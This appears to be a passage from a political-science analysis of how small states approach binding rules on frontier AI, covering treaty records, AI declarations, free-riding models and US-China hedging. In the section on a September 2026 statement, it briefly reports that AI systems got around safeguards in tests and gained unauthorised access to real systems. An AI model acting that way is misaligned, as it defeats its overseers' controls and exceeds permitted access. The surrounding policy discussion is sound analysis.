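The treaties differ in whom they bind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Those five powers also belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all its members. The nuclear test ban treaty is not yet in force because 44 listed countries must ratify it first, and Israel, the United States and China are among those that have not.

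The United States, Russia and China have not joined either the landmine ban or the cluster munitions ban. Governments without great-power status pushed those treaties through. Canada led the landmine negotiations and hosted the signing in Ottawa, and Norway did the same for cluster munitions in Oslo. By Gruber's reasoning, these two rows are the table's best evidence of what the four countries prefer, because no great power was making it a disadvantage to stay out. Two of the four joined.

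The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to Gruber's model. Its members restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which gives countries with large chemical industries, such as Singapore and Switzerland, a strong reason to join whatever they think of the rules. But Switzerland ratified two years before the United States, so it can't just have been following the US.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the only treaty in the table that deals with AI. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the EU. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty focused on AI governance. Canada and Israel helped to draft it, along with the United States and Japan, according to Data Phoenix.

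Singapore could not sign the convention because it did not take part in the drafting. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the outside countries that took part could sign. Others can join only after the convention enters into force and they receive an invitation. Singapore's absence is therefore not evidence that it dislikes binding rules on AI.

Ratification has been slow. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026 and none by Canada or Israel. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It was still not in force in mid-June, when Albania signed.

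The AI convention is binding, but it is quite soft on Abbott and Snidal's other two measures. Members must protect human rights when public bodies use AI, and must deal with the risks from private companies, though they can choose how. They report to a conference of the members, but no court can rule against them. The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Most research on systems not yet in use is also exempt, so a company could train the largest model in history without breaching the convention.

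Israel signed this convention on the day it opened for signature. It was not a party to any of the arms-control treaties in the table, so the convention's exemptions for defence and security may well have influenced its decision. That would fit Abbott and Snidal's view that sovereignty costs are highest where a rule affects national security.

### Four non-binding texts on AI

Governments have signed far more voluntary statements on AI than treaties. At a summit hosted by Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on research.

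The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a broader statement on access, sustainability and trust. The Prime Minister of Canada published the list of signatories, which has 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The statement mentions safety mostly when it refers to the earlier summits.

The leaders of Norway and Finland headed the next text, published on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders or ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. It points to AI systems that got around safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The signers want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators assess them. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents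 and develop common standards. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed thresholds.

That last request comes closest to hard law, because states would have to delegate real authority to an institution with powers of verification. But agreeing to "explore" one doesn't commit them to anything. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing.

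The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting that President Macron hosted. It cites the September statement as part of its groundwork. Companies signed it as well as governments, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Its commitments fall under three headings:

- **Evaluation.** Signers will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse and loss of control. They will publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and set up a public repository.
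- **Responsibility.** Developers will follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. They will disclose what their models can do and the known risks, and will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to have ways of shutting a model down, even during training and internal use.
- **Warning.** Signers will share information about serious cyber and AI control incidents and try to agree on how to classify them. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

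The September statement asks companies for testing before release and independent evaluation, but it has no equivalent of the shutdown promise. The rest of the declaration is soft, with no deadline, no limit on the models signers may build and no penalty. Signers will explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help, which is more cautious than the September statement's request for an institution. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

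Even the wording of the call isn't quite settled. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the urgent priorities, but the same passage in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word. Ottawa may just have published an earlier draft, but the difference matters because a restraint regime would depend on verification more than on anything else in the text.

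Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first states to sign. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The table compares the four countries' signatures with those of the United States and China.

| Text | Canada | Israel | Singapore | Switzerland | United States | China |
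|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 (list of 10 November) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

A "no" in this table is weaker evidence than a blank in the treaty table. Governments are sometimes missing from a list because nobody asked them or because the paperwork was late, and both of the 2026 texts were open to further signatures. Matching columns are also weak evidence that two countries share a motive. Switzerland's column matches China's, which is surely a coincidence, while Israel's matches that of the United States, which may reflect its dependence on an American patron.

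The larger powers' behaviour is more informative. Britain, France and Japan did not sign the September text, which proposed an international institution, but all three signed the softer one in November. Abbott and Snidal would expect that of stronger states, but France also had its own reason to favour the November text because it was the host.

### Size or security?

Size explains little of the variation in the treaty table. Israel and Switzerland have similar populations, yet Switzerland has ratified all five arms-control treaties and Israel has ratified none. Canada, which has more than four times as many people as Switzerland, has also ratified all five.

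The voluntary texts show a similar pattern. Ten of the twenty countries behind the September statement have fewer than 10 million people, about the same share as among UN members.

A country's security situation matches its treaty record much more closely. The more exposed a country is, the fewer of these treaties it has ratified. Canada has the United States as a neighbour and protector, and Switzerland is surrounded by friendly countries. Israel has fought several wars with its neighbours and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Singapore is at peace, but it is a tiny island between much larger countries and relies on conscription for its defence.

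Four countries are a small sample, but recent events in northern Europe support the same conclusion. The threat from Russia, rather than any change in size, led Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland to decide in 2025 to leave the landmine ban. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Eight months later its president and prime minister signed a statement calling for control of frontier AI, as did Estonia and Latvia. Evidently a government can leave one binding agreement and still want a new one on a different subject.

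Part of the hard-law argument could still hold if Singapore wants binding rules only when they restrain stronger countries, since other rules would not protect it. It ratified the treaties that the great powers had at least signed, and stayed out of the two that the United States, Russia and China had all rejected. By joining the landmine ban, Singapore would have given up a weapon without restraining any great power. But it would have made the same choices if it were simply worried about defence, so the table does not show which explanation is right.

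Arms-control treaties are also a biased test of this preference, because they deal only with security. All four countries, including Israel, belong to the WTO and accepted its binding system for settling disputes. That supports the idea that small states like binding rules when their defence is not at stake. But nearly every large country accepted the system too, so this doesn't show that small states like binding rules more than large ones do.

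Small states' support for binding rules on frontier AI may depend largely on whether governments come to see the models mainly as products or as weapons. Israel signed a convention that exempted defence and national security. An agreement to restrain frontier AI would miss some of the most dangerous uses if it made the same exemption, and as the models get better at breaking into computer systems, it becomes harder for a country that faces security threats to give them up.

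## Would small states free-ride on other countries' AI restraint?

A small state could want strict limits on frontier AI but leave it to other countries to adopt them. If the United States and China slowed down, people everywhere would be safer from a dangerous model, even if their own governments had given up nothing. Small-state theorists expect governments in this position to free-ride, a prediction they take from an economic model of NATO in which contributing means paying for soldiers and weapons. Contributing to AI restraint could mean several things, and the prediction depends on which one is meant.

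### How the small exploit the great

In the 1960s many Americans complained that their country paid too much for Europe's defence. The European allies spent a smaller share of their income on defence than the United States did, even though they were closer to the Soviet army and less able to defend themselves. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explained why in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. Deterrence is a public good, meaning that nobody can easily stop an ally from enjoying it, and protecting one more country costs the others little. Each government therefore stops spending when more defence is no longer worth the price to itself, ignoring the benefit to its allies.

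The same reasoning applies to AI restraint. In a two-country example, let Q be the total amount of restraint. Country i gains b_i ln(Q) from it and loses 1 for each unit it contributes itself. One more unit is worth about b_i/Q to country i, which falls as Q grows. Country i keeps contributing until that value falls to 1, which happens when the total reaches b_i, including whatever the other country contributes.

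Suppose b is 10 for the large country and 2 for the small one. The large country contributes 10. One more unit would then be worth only 0.2 to the small country but would cost it 1, so it contributes nothing and still receives a sixth of the benefit. If the small country did contribute 2, the large country would cut its contribution to 8, and the total would still be 10.

Together the two countries value one more unit at 12/Q, so their best joint total is 12. The shortfall is modest here, and closing it would gain them less than a fifth of a unit combined, so free-riding by a small country can be unfair without doing much damage.

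A fixed rule for sharing costs would solve the problem. If the small country paid a sixth of the cost of every unit and the large one paid the rest, both would want 12 units in total. Governments could fund an AI inspectorate this way, though Olson and Zeckhauser noted that many UN members, especially smaller ones, had failed to pay their quotas.

The small country contributes exactly zero because the example is simplified. In a fuller version of the model, a small ally spends something, but its share of the costs is smaller than its share of the benefits. Allies also spend more when their forces serve national purposes, as Portugal's did in Angola. Similarly, a government might pay for AI testers partly because it wants their expertise at home.

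Olson and Zeckhauser also argued that the small ally usually has the advantage in bargaining over costs, because the large one can't credibly threaten to stop defending itself. Similarly, the United States couldn't easily threaten to build a model it considered dangerous if Singapore didn't contribute its share.

### What NATO spending shows

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their model on the defence budgets of 14 NATO members in 1964. As the model predicted, larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. The United States spent 9 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent.

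This pattern did not last. Later work by Todd Sandler and John Forbes put the correlation at 0.32 in 1960 and 0.10 in 1975. They attributed the decline to NATO's move towards weapons that mainly protected the country that owned them, which gave small allies more reason to buy their own.

The correlation was also doubtful evidence from the start. The United States had troops and interests all over the world and would have spent more than Denmark even without NATO. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, therefore looked at growth in military spending rather than its level, using 395 observations of 12 allies from 1956 to 1988. For each ally, they estimated how much its spending growth responded to growth in American spending and, in years when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending, to growth in Soviet spending. They counted an ally as a free-rider if the two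 responses added up to less than 1.

The table ranks the allies by the size of their economies in 1964 and shows Olson and Zeckhauser's spending figures beside the sum of Plümper and Neumayer's two estimates.

| Ally | National income, 1964 (US$ billions) | Defence share of income, 1964 | Combined response, 1956–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 88.9 | 5.5% | 0.63 |
| Britain | 79.5 | 7.0% | −0.36 |
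| France | 73.4 | 6.7% | −0.25 |
| Italy | 43.6 | 4.1% | 0.16 |
| Canada | 38.1 | 4.4% | −0.15 |
| Netherlands | 15.0 | 4.9% | 0.00 |
| Belgium | 13.4 | 3.7% | −0.16 |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3% | 0.37 |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8% | −0.19 |
| Norway | 5.6 | 3.9% | 0.51 |
| Greece | 4.3 | 4.2% | 0.13 |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7% | 1.12 |

Every ally fell below 1 except Portugal, which was a dictatorship for most of the period, though West Germany's result was less certain than the rest. But free-riding had almost no relation to the size of an ally's economy (a correlation of 0.10). Norway and Denmark free-rode less than Britain, France and Canada. With Portugal excluded, allies that bordered the Warsaw Pact or were within 150 miles of it by sea free-rode less than the others (a correlation of −0.72).

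The sample is only twelve countries, and growth rates don't show where each country began. Britain, for example, has the worst score but was already spending 7 percent of its income on defence in 1964. Still, the result counts against the claim that the smallest allies free-ride most. A study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, summarised in PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?*, also challenges that claim.

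The model holds up better than the claim about size. In the model, b is how much a country values the shared benefit, and national income was only a convenient stand-in for b. Olson and Zeckhauser expected a country on the enemy's border to value defence more than a distant country would. For AI, a government's fear of frontier models may predict its contribution to restraint better than its GDP does.

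Fear can also remove the tendency to free-ride. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces joined the fight, because in an all-out war a country wants all the defence it can get. A serious AI accident might similarly discourage small governments from free-riding.

### When the smallest contribution sets the level

The NATO model adds contributions together, so one country can make up for another's shortfall. Some shared benefits depend instead on the smallest contribution. A sea wall around an island, for example, protects it only as well as the lowest stretch. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called this the weakest-link case and contrasted it with the best-shot case, in which only the largest contribution counts. A vaccine is roughly a best-shot good, because one successful laboratory is enough.

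Hirshleifer expected the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this ordering experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989).

If Q is the smaller of the two contributions, the small country in the example can't free-ride on the large one, because Q would be zero if it contributed nothing. It therefore contributes 2, the most it finds worthwhile. The large country would like 10, but the small country's contribution limits Q to 2, so the large country also stops there because anything more would be wasted.

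If both countries had a b of 6, each would contribute 6, which is also the best joint level. They fall short when their values are unequal. With values of 10 and 2, the best joint level is still 6, because together the countries value another unit at 12/Q and both must contribute it. They reach only 2, a third of that level, whereas in the NATO version they reached five sixths of the best total.

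Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to the article shows why persuasion won't close the gap. Beyond the level the small country prefers, one country can gain only if the other loses. Going from 2 to 6 would leave the small country about 1.8 worse off and the large country about 7 better off. Any payment between those amounts would benefit both, so the large country should pay the small one.

Paying small countries gets harder as their number grows. The large country could afford to bring three of them up to 6, but with four it would have to settle for a lower level. A government might also exaggerate its reluctance to be paid more.

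### Which model fits AI restraint?

A country that cannot train frontier models benefits from American and Chinese restraint without giving anything up, but its own restraint would make little difference because it has no frontier training to stop. It can offer money, testers and diplomatic support, which add up across countries as defence spending does in NATO. As in the NATO model, its government will probably contribute less than its share, and the others can make up the difference. This could change if developers learn to train dangerous models with much less compute, because more countries would then have something to give up.

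A country that could host displaced laboratories or chips is closer to the weakest-link case. But it would still need to import chips, and large data centres take time to build, so it would probably undo only part of other countries' restraint.

Partial leakage corresponds to Hirshleifer's intermediate cases, in which the smallest contribution counts most and larger ones count less. Suppose the larger contribution counts for half. The large country still contributes 10, which now produces only 5 units of effective restraint. One more unit is worth 0.4 to the small country and costs it 1, so it goes back to contributing nothing, even though the two countries would do best if each contributed 6, for an effective total of 9.

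In this example, the small country starts to contribute only when the larger contribution counts for less than a fifth. Hosting therefore removes the incentive to free-ride only if leakage is nearly complete. When leakage is more moderate, the small country free-rides as it did in the NATO model, but does far more damage.

The example probably understates the temptation to free-ride, because it fixes the cost of each unit of restraint at 1. In practice, the more strictly other countries limited their laboratories, the more a small country could earn by admitting them. If refusing them cost it 2 per unit, it would stop at 1 unit rather than 2, even in the pure weakest-link case.

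A country whose researchers could move abroad has less control over what it contributes to AI development. A democracy can refuse to license a data centre, but it can't reasonably forbid its engineers to take jobs abroad. Stopping them wouldn't achieve much on its own either, because other countries train engineers too. The country that receives the engineers has more influence, because they need chips to train a large model, and a government can find a data centre more easily than it can track a person's ideas.

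Training methods are different, because one publication can spread a technique everywhere. If governments agreed to keep some methods secret, a single university could undo the agreement by publishing them, which makes secrecy close to a pure weakest-link good. Small countries with strong universities would be asked to give up some of the openness that attracts researchers, and would have a good case for compensation. Research on making AI safer is closer to a best-shot good, because one good published method could help everyone. Hirshleifer would expect the most free-riding on this kind of research.

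### Why self-enforcing agreements tend to stay small

No world court or police force can make governments keep an agreement to stop free-riding, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share the problem.

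A chapter published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives an example of Barrett's model in which ten identical countries reduce pollution. Each country gains 10 for every unit of reduction by any country, but each additional unit it reduces itself costs more than the last. Countries that join the agreement choose the level of reduction that is best for the members as a group, while each outsider chooses the level that is best for itself.

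| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

An agreement of all ten countries would collapse because the first to leave would go from 20,000 to 32,600. With three members, an outsider gets 6,200 and would get only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. Only three countries stay in, and they achieve about 12 percent of the possible gain from cooperation.

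Repeated dealings reduce free-riding a little. Countries could threaten to stop cooperating forever if anyone cheated, but the threat isn't believable, because they would all do better by starting again. Barrett (1999) allowed for such renegotiation and found that the number of countries that could sustain full cooperation varied from problem to problem, and that for some problems even three were too many. An agreement of about 200 countries could hold only when there was little to gain from it.

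Barrett's model is less discouraging for AI than for pollution, because two countries lead frontier development, and in the model both countries sign when there are only two. The model leaves out the military rivalry between the United States and China, so a deal between them may still fail. But they could start without dozens of small states. They would later need the countries where AI companies would be likely to move to join the deal.

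### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out costly

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then used in refrigerators and spray cans. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, 46 countries ratified it at first and membership became universal in 2009. Restrictions on trade with non-members were a major reason membership grew.

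*Article 4*, the UN Environment Programme's published text of these measures, required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. It also provided for bans on products containing the chemicals and required members to discourage exports of the technology for making them. A non-member could be exempted, and so keep its trade, only if the members found that it was complying fully with the limits and had submitted the data to prove it.

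In the ten-country table, the fourth country loses 600 by joining, so it would join if a trade ban made outsiders lose 700. The tenth would join only if the penalty exceeded 12,600, because it could otherwise free-ride on nine members. But a ban also does more harm as membership grows, because outsiders have fewer countries left to trade with. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, notes that sanctions can make joining a coordination problem, in which each country prefers to be a member if enough others are.

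A threat of sanctions has to be believable, but sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them, and larger sanctions hurt more. Members of the Montreal Protocol had a reason to go ahead anyway, because without the bans CFC production could have moved to non-members. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that this made the threat credible enough that members never had to carry it out.

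Members combined the threat of sanctions with payment. From 1990 they covered developing countries' costs of complying through a fund, to which rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. The payments made the sanctions fairer, but they also moved some of the free-riding problem to the rich countries, each of which would have preferred the others to pay.

Luck also helped the Montreal Protocol. Substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, and CFC manufacturers were well placed to sell them. Slowing frontier AI could cost its developers much more than the CFC phase-out cost those manufacturers.

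Even so, chips would suit trade measures better than greenhouse gases do. Almost every product causes some emissions, and customs officers can't tell how much by looking at it, whereas advanced chips are specific objects from a few manufacturers. Withholding chips from a haven would also stop it from undoing other countries' restraint, so exporting countries would have the same kind of reason to act as the Montreal Protocol's members had. A ban on everything made with AI would be unworkable. The Protocol's members considered a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and dropped it as impractical.

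### Shared models and chips as a club good

Members of an AI agreement could also offer a reward that outsiders don't get, such as chips or use of an approved model. Economists call such a benefit a club good.

In the NATO version of the example, suppose a treaty fixes the large country's contribution at 10, and the small country must contribute 2 if it joins. Joining raises the total from 10 to 12, which is worth about 0.36 to the small country, so it loses about 1.64. If membership also brings access to models or chips worth more than 1.64, it joins.

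As with shelter, the reward for joining the club is worth less to a country that can get something nearly as good elsewhere, including through a bilateral deal with its patron. The club would be most attractive if American and Chinese suppliers both followed its rules, and least attractive if one of them used free access to win over countries that stayed out.

Members would also need confidence that the reward would last. Suppose access is worth 3 to a small state, but its government sees an even chance of losing it. The expected value is then 1.5, which is too little for the state to join. After the sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a promise of access would be worth more with a guarantee that Washington couldn't suspend that access on its own.

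Chips are a risky reward because they add to what a member could do if it later broke the agreement. Running approved models for members on inspected computers would be safer, but it would leave them dependent on whoever operated the computers. A compromise would be to install the chips in a member's own territory and let inspectors check how it used them.

### How could anyone tell who was free-riding?

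The membership list would reveal only one of several ways a state could free-ride. To detect the rest, other countries would need to watch what governments did after the limits began.

| Behaviour | Evidence for it | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out | The government says it wants the limits but refuses to join even on cheap terms | It had no invitation, or it opposes the limits |
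| Signing without enforcing | The government passes no inspection law, hires few inspectors, or can't account for imported chips | It is trying but has too few engineers |
| Profiting as a haven | Chips, power contracts and frontier laboratories move there soon after limits begin elsewhere, and the government courts them | Its data centres were already growing at that pace |

A country can stay out of an agreement on AI restraint without free-riding. Barrett distinguishes countries that want a benefit but leave others to provide it from countries that don't want it at all. A state could also stay out to remain neutral and still follow every rule. Under an exemption like the Montreal Protocol's, it could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

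Signing without enforcing is harder to spot, and Canada has done something close to it. It ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and accepted a target for 2008 to 2012 of 6 percent below its 1990 emissions. By Barrett's figures, its 2005 emissions were 25 percent above the 1990 level, while emissions in the United States, which had refused to ratify, were up 16 percent. Switzerland also ratified and was about 10 percentage points above its target in 2005, though it still had time to meet it.

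Kyoto's penalty was too weak to prevent free-riding. A country that exceeded its emissions target was supposed to make up the excess plus 30 percent in the next period. But it could demand a generous new target before agreeing to continue, or miss that one too. Canada withdrew from the protocol in 2012. An AI agreement would need penalties that other members could impose themselves, such as stopping chip deliveries.

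The haven would do the most damage, and it could be a member of the agreement. A government might sign, inspect its universities carefully and not inspect a foreign company's data centre. To detect this, inspectors would need to compare chip exporters' sales records with the number of chips they found and the electricity the sites used. They would also need figures from before the limits began, because a sudden influx of chips would otherwise be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth. Governments could start collecting those figures now, before any country has a reason to hide them.

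## How do small states hedge between the United States and China?

A government that hasn't decided whether to accept limits on frontier AI still has to buy chips and models from someone. It can commit to American or Chinese suppliers, or it can keep useful ties with both and put off the choice. Scholars call the second approach hedging. In 2026 Kazakhstan hedged more openly than any other country by joining both Pax Silica and WAICO. US officials then drafted a letter telling partner countries that they could not belong to both.

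### What counts as hedging

Hedging is a middle course between balancing against a strong power and bandwagoning with it. Cheng-Chwee Kuik, a political scientist at the National University of Malaysia, describes it as insurance for when the stakes are high and the future is unclear.

In his account, a hedging state avoids firm alignment with either rival. It takes contradictory measures that offset one another, such as courting a power while quietly preparing for that power to turn hostile. It uses these measures to build a fallback position in case its main strategy fails.

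Malaysia, one of Kuik's main examples, trades heavily with China and has joined its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. It also trains with American forces and belongs to a defence arrangement with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore. Malaysia benefits from the Chinese ties if relations stay good, and the defence ties give it some protection if they don't.

Hedging is hard to reconcile with shelter theory, which expects a small state to find a patron and stay close to it. A state could hedge and still have a patron by taking military protection from one power and trading with the other. But nearly every country in Asia does this, and critics have questioned whether the term "hedging" is meaningful if it covers them all.

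### Is every country hedging?

Darren Lim and Zack Cooper argued in a 2015 article, *Reassessing Hedging*, that scholars had defined hedging too broadly. An American ally gives up very little by trading with China, so the trade is weak evidence of its alignment. They proposed to count a state as hedging only if it sends ambiguous signals about whose security interests it shares, because a state that does so keeps its freedom of action but gets weaker protection. By this test, treaty allies such as Japan and South Korea are mostly not hedging.

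In 2019, Jürgen Haacke also found that scholars used "hedging" for too many different policies. He wanted to reserve the word for the way states handle security risks, meaning dangers that may or may not arise. By his definition, a state that responds to a threat it already faces isn't hedging, and is usually balancing instead.

In reply, Kuik defended a broader view of hedging in *Getting Hedging Right* (2021). Small states face economic and political risks as well as military ones, and they often offset a risk in one field with a measure in another. A government might defer to Beijing in its public statements while strengthening its defence ties with Washington. A definition limited to security would leave out the public deference.

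Kuik's broader view suits AI better, because the same chips and models serve banks, hospitals and armies. But Lim and Cooper's point about cost still applies. Using a free Chinese model alongside an American one is hedging only when a government keeps the second supplier as insurance and accepts some expense or friction to do so.

### When hedging is possible

Hedging makes sense only while it is unclear which power will prevail. If one were sure to win, a small state would do better to join it early, while its support still mattered. American companies lead in frontier AI, but Chinese models have gained on them quickly enough that a government can reasonably be unsure which country will prevail.

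Hedging also makes sense only when a state faces moderate danger. A state in no danger has little reason to hedge, while one that expects an attack needs an ally that will fight for it. That ally will want to know which side the state supports.

Finally, both powers have to tolerate hedging. Kuik wrote in 2008 that hedging depended on the absence of an all-out rivalry that would force smaller states to take sides. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, published in AI Frontiers, gives a reason to expect less tolerance in AI. A government that believes advanced AI will decide wars will guard its best systems from third countries as well as from its rival, and it will worry especially about hedgers because they routinely deal with that rival.

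### Chips, cloud, models and standards

An AI system depends on several layers of technology, and a state can hedge much more easily in some than in others. Kazakhstan is a useful example because it has tried to hedge in most of them. The table draws on RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* and an Astana Times opinion article, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026).

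| Layer | Suppliers or partners in Kazakhstan | Can a small state keep an American and a Chinese supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, for both national supercomputers | Hardly, for large projects |
| Cloud services | Google Cloud, which has agreed to run a site in Astana | Yes, at some expense |
| Closed models | OpenAI, with licences for teachers | Yes, but either government can cut off access |
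| Open-weight and national models | Meta's published weights for two Kazakh-language models, and China's 01.AI for a third | Yes, cheaply |
| Standards and institutions | Pax Silica and WAICO | Yes, until their rules conflict |

Chips are the hardest layer to hedge. Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence before it could launch its first supercomputer. It now plans a $10 billion data centre complex with 100,000 Nvidia processors at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city. Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative, but programmers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips before it will run on Huawei's. The US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, even outside the United States. A country that bought Ascend chips as insurance might therefore put its Nvidia supply at risk.

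Hedging is easier with cloud services, because a customer can move data and programs between providers if it has planned for that, though many haven't. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) warns that customers can become locked in without noticing, as they build up data in one company's format and train staff on one company's tools. Buying from both Google and Microsoft reduces that problem, but it does not protect against an order from the US government, which both companies would have to obey. To hedge against such an order, a state needs suppliers controlled by different governments.

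The same is true of closed models, which run only on the developer's servers. The restrictions of June 2026 affected Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks of each other. Chinese closed models are under a different government, which may restrict them too. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some of China's leading models (published in The Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*).

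Open-weight models are the easiest layer of the AI stack to hedge, because a government can download both American and Chinese models and keep them. It still needs engineers who know how to run them, and it has no guarantee that the developers will publish the next versions.

For now, a small state can easily hedge on standards by sending delegates to both American-led and Chinese-led meetings and letting its companies certify their products under both sets of rules. This would stop working if one side demanded something the other forbids, for example if Washington required a partner to keep Chinese equipment out of its data centres.

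The layers also depend on one another. A Chinese model running on an American company's cloud stops working if the company ends the service, and one running on a country's own Nvidia chips becomes slow and expensive as the chips wear out. Kazakhstan has a fallback for language models but hardly any for the chips that run them.

### How South Korea bought time

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies how South Korea, Singapore and India have dealt with the US-China rivalry. Tran calls them technological swing states, meaning that they have real technical capacity but cannot impose rules on others. Nobody can fully verify what a rival's AI can do or predict whose technology will prevail, so a state that commits early may get stuck with the wrong standards and suppliers. Tran concludes that delay can be a sensible policy and presents South Korea as the main example.

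South Korea depends heavily on both powers. It is the world's second-largest chip producer and makes over 60 percent of all memory chips. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, and Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories there. But it relies on the United States for its defence and for chipmaking equipment.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, which threatened those factories. South Korea negotiated a one-year exemption. In 2023 the United States extended it indefinitely by making the factories "validated end-users", a status that let them receive American equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. Tran compares the exemptions to a financial option because they let the companies postpone investment decisions worth billions of dollars until they knew more.

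The "indefinite" exemption lasted about two years. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would end the exemption at the close of the year, and it later gave the companies annual licences for 2026 instead. South Korea had gained more than three years of continued production at its factories, but it then had to seek permission every year.

Tran also credits South Korea with winning top-tier status under the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 American plan to ration AI chip exports. That status gave even less protection, because the Trump administration scrapped the framework in May 2025, before it took effect.

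According to Tran, hedging gave South Korea leverage because Washington feared that too much pressure would push Seoul towards Beijing. That is plausible, but the case doesn't establish it. The United States gave a similar exemption to the Taiwanese company TSMC for its factory in Nanjing, although few people expect Taiwan to side with Beijing. A simpler explanation is that Washington didn't want to damage companies whose chips American industry needs. If so, South Korea would have got its exemption even without hedging.

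It is also doubtful that South Korea was hedging at all. It has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1953 and was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, so it fails Lim and Cooper's test and arguably the first part of Kuik's. Tran does not assume that the three governments acted on a deliberate strategy, or offer a full causal theory. The paper shows how delay can be useful to a state caught between two powers, but three selected cases can't show how often delay works.

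### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

The draft letter that Reuters reported in August suggested that the United States might not tolerate hedging. In it, officials ruled out combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives", wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", and urged the recipients to "choose deliberately".

A US official told Reuters the letter was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". The official thought a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining a Chinese initiative that promoted a competing one. China's embassy in Washington replied that politicising trade and technology would only hold back AI.

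Kazakhstan was the obvious target because it is the only country known to have joined both groups. It has critical minerals that Washington wants and a long border with China. President Tokayev was in Shanghai for China's main AI conference three weeks after his AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration. He stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph and opened his speech in Mandarin. According to the Astana Times, Kazakhstan offers Washington support for American-backed norms and a place to promote them, and offers Beijing Kazakh participation in a new institution.

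Kazakhstan's policy fits Kuik's definition of hedging fairly well. The country has not aligned firmly with either side, and its two memberships work against each other. Its fallback position is weak, because its largest projects all need American chips. The threat of exclusion also gives its policy the kind of downside that Lim and Cooper look for, whereas before August joining both groups had seemed to have almost none.

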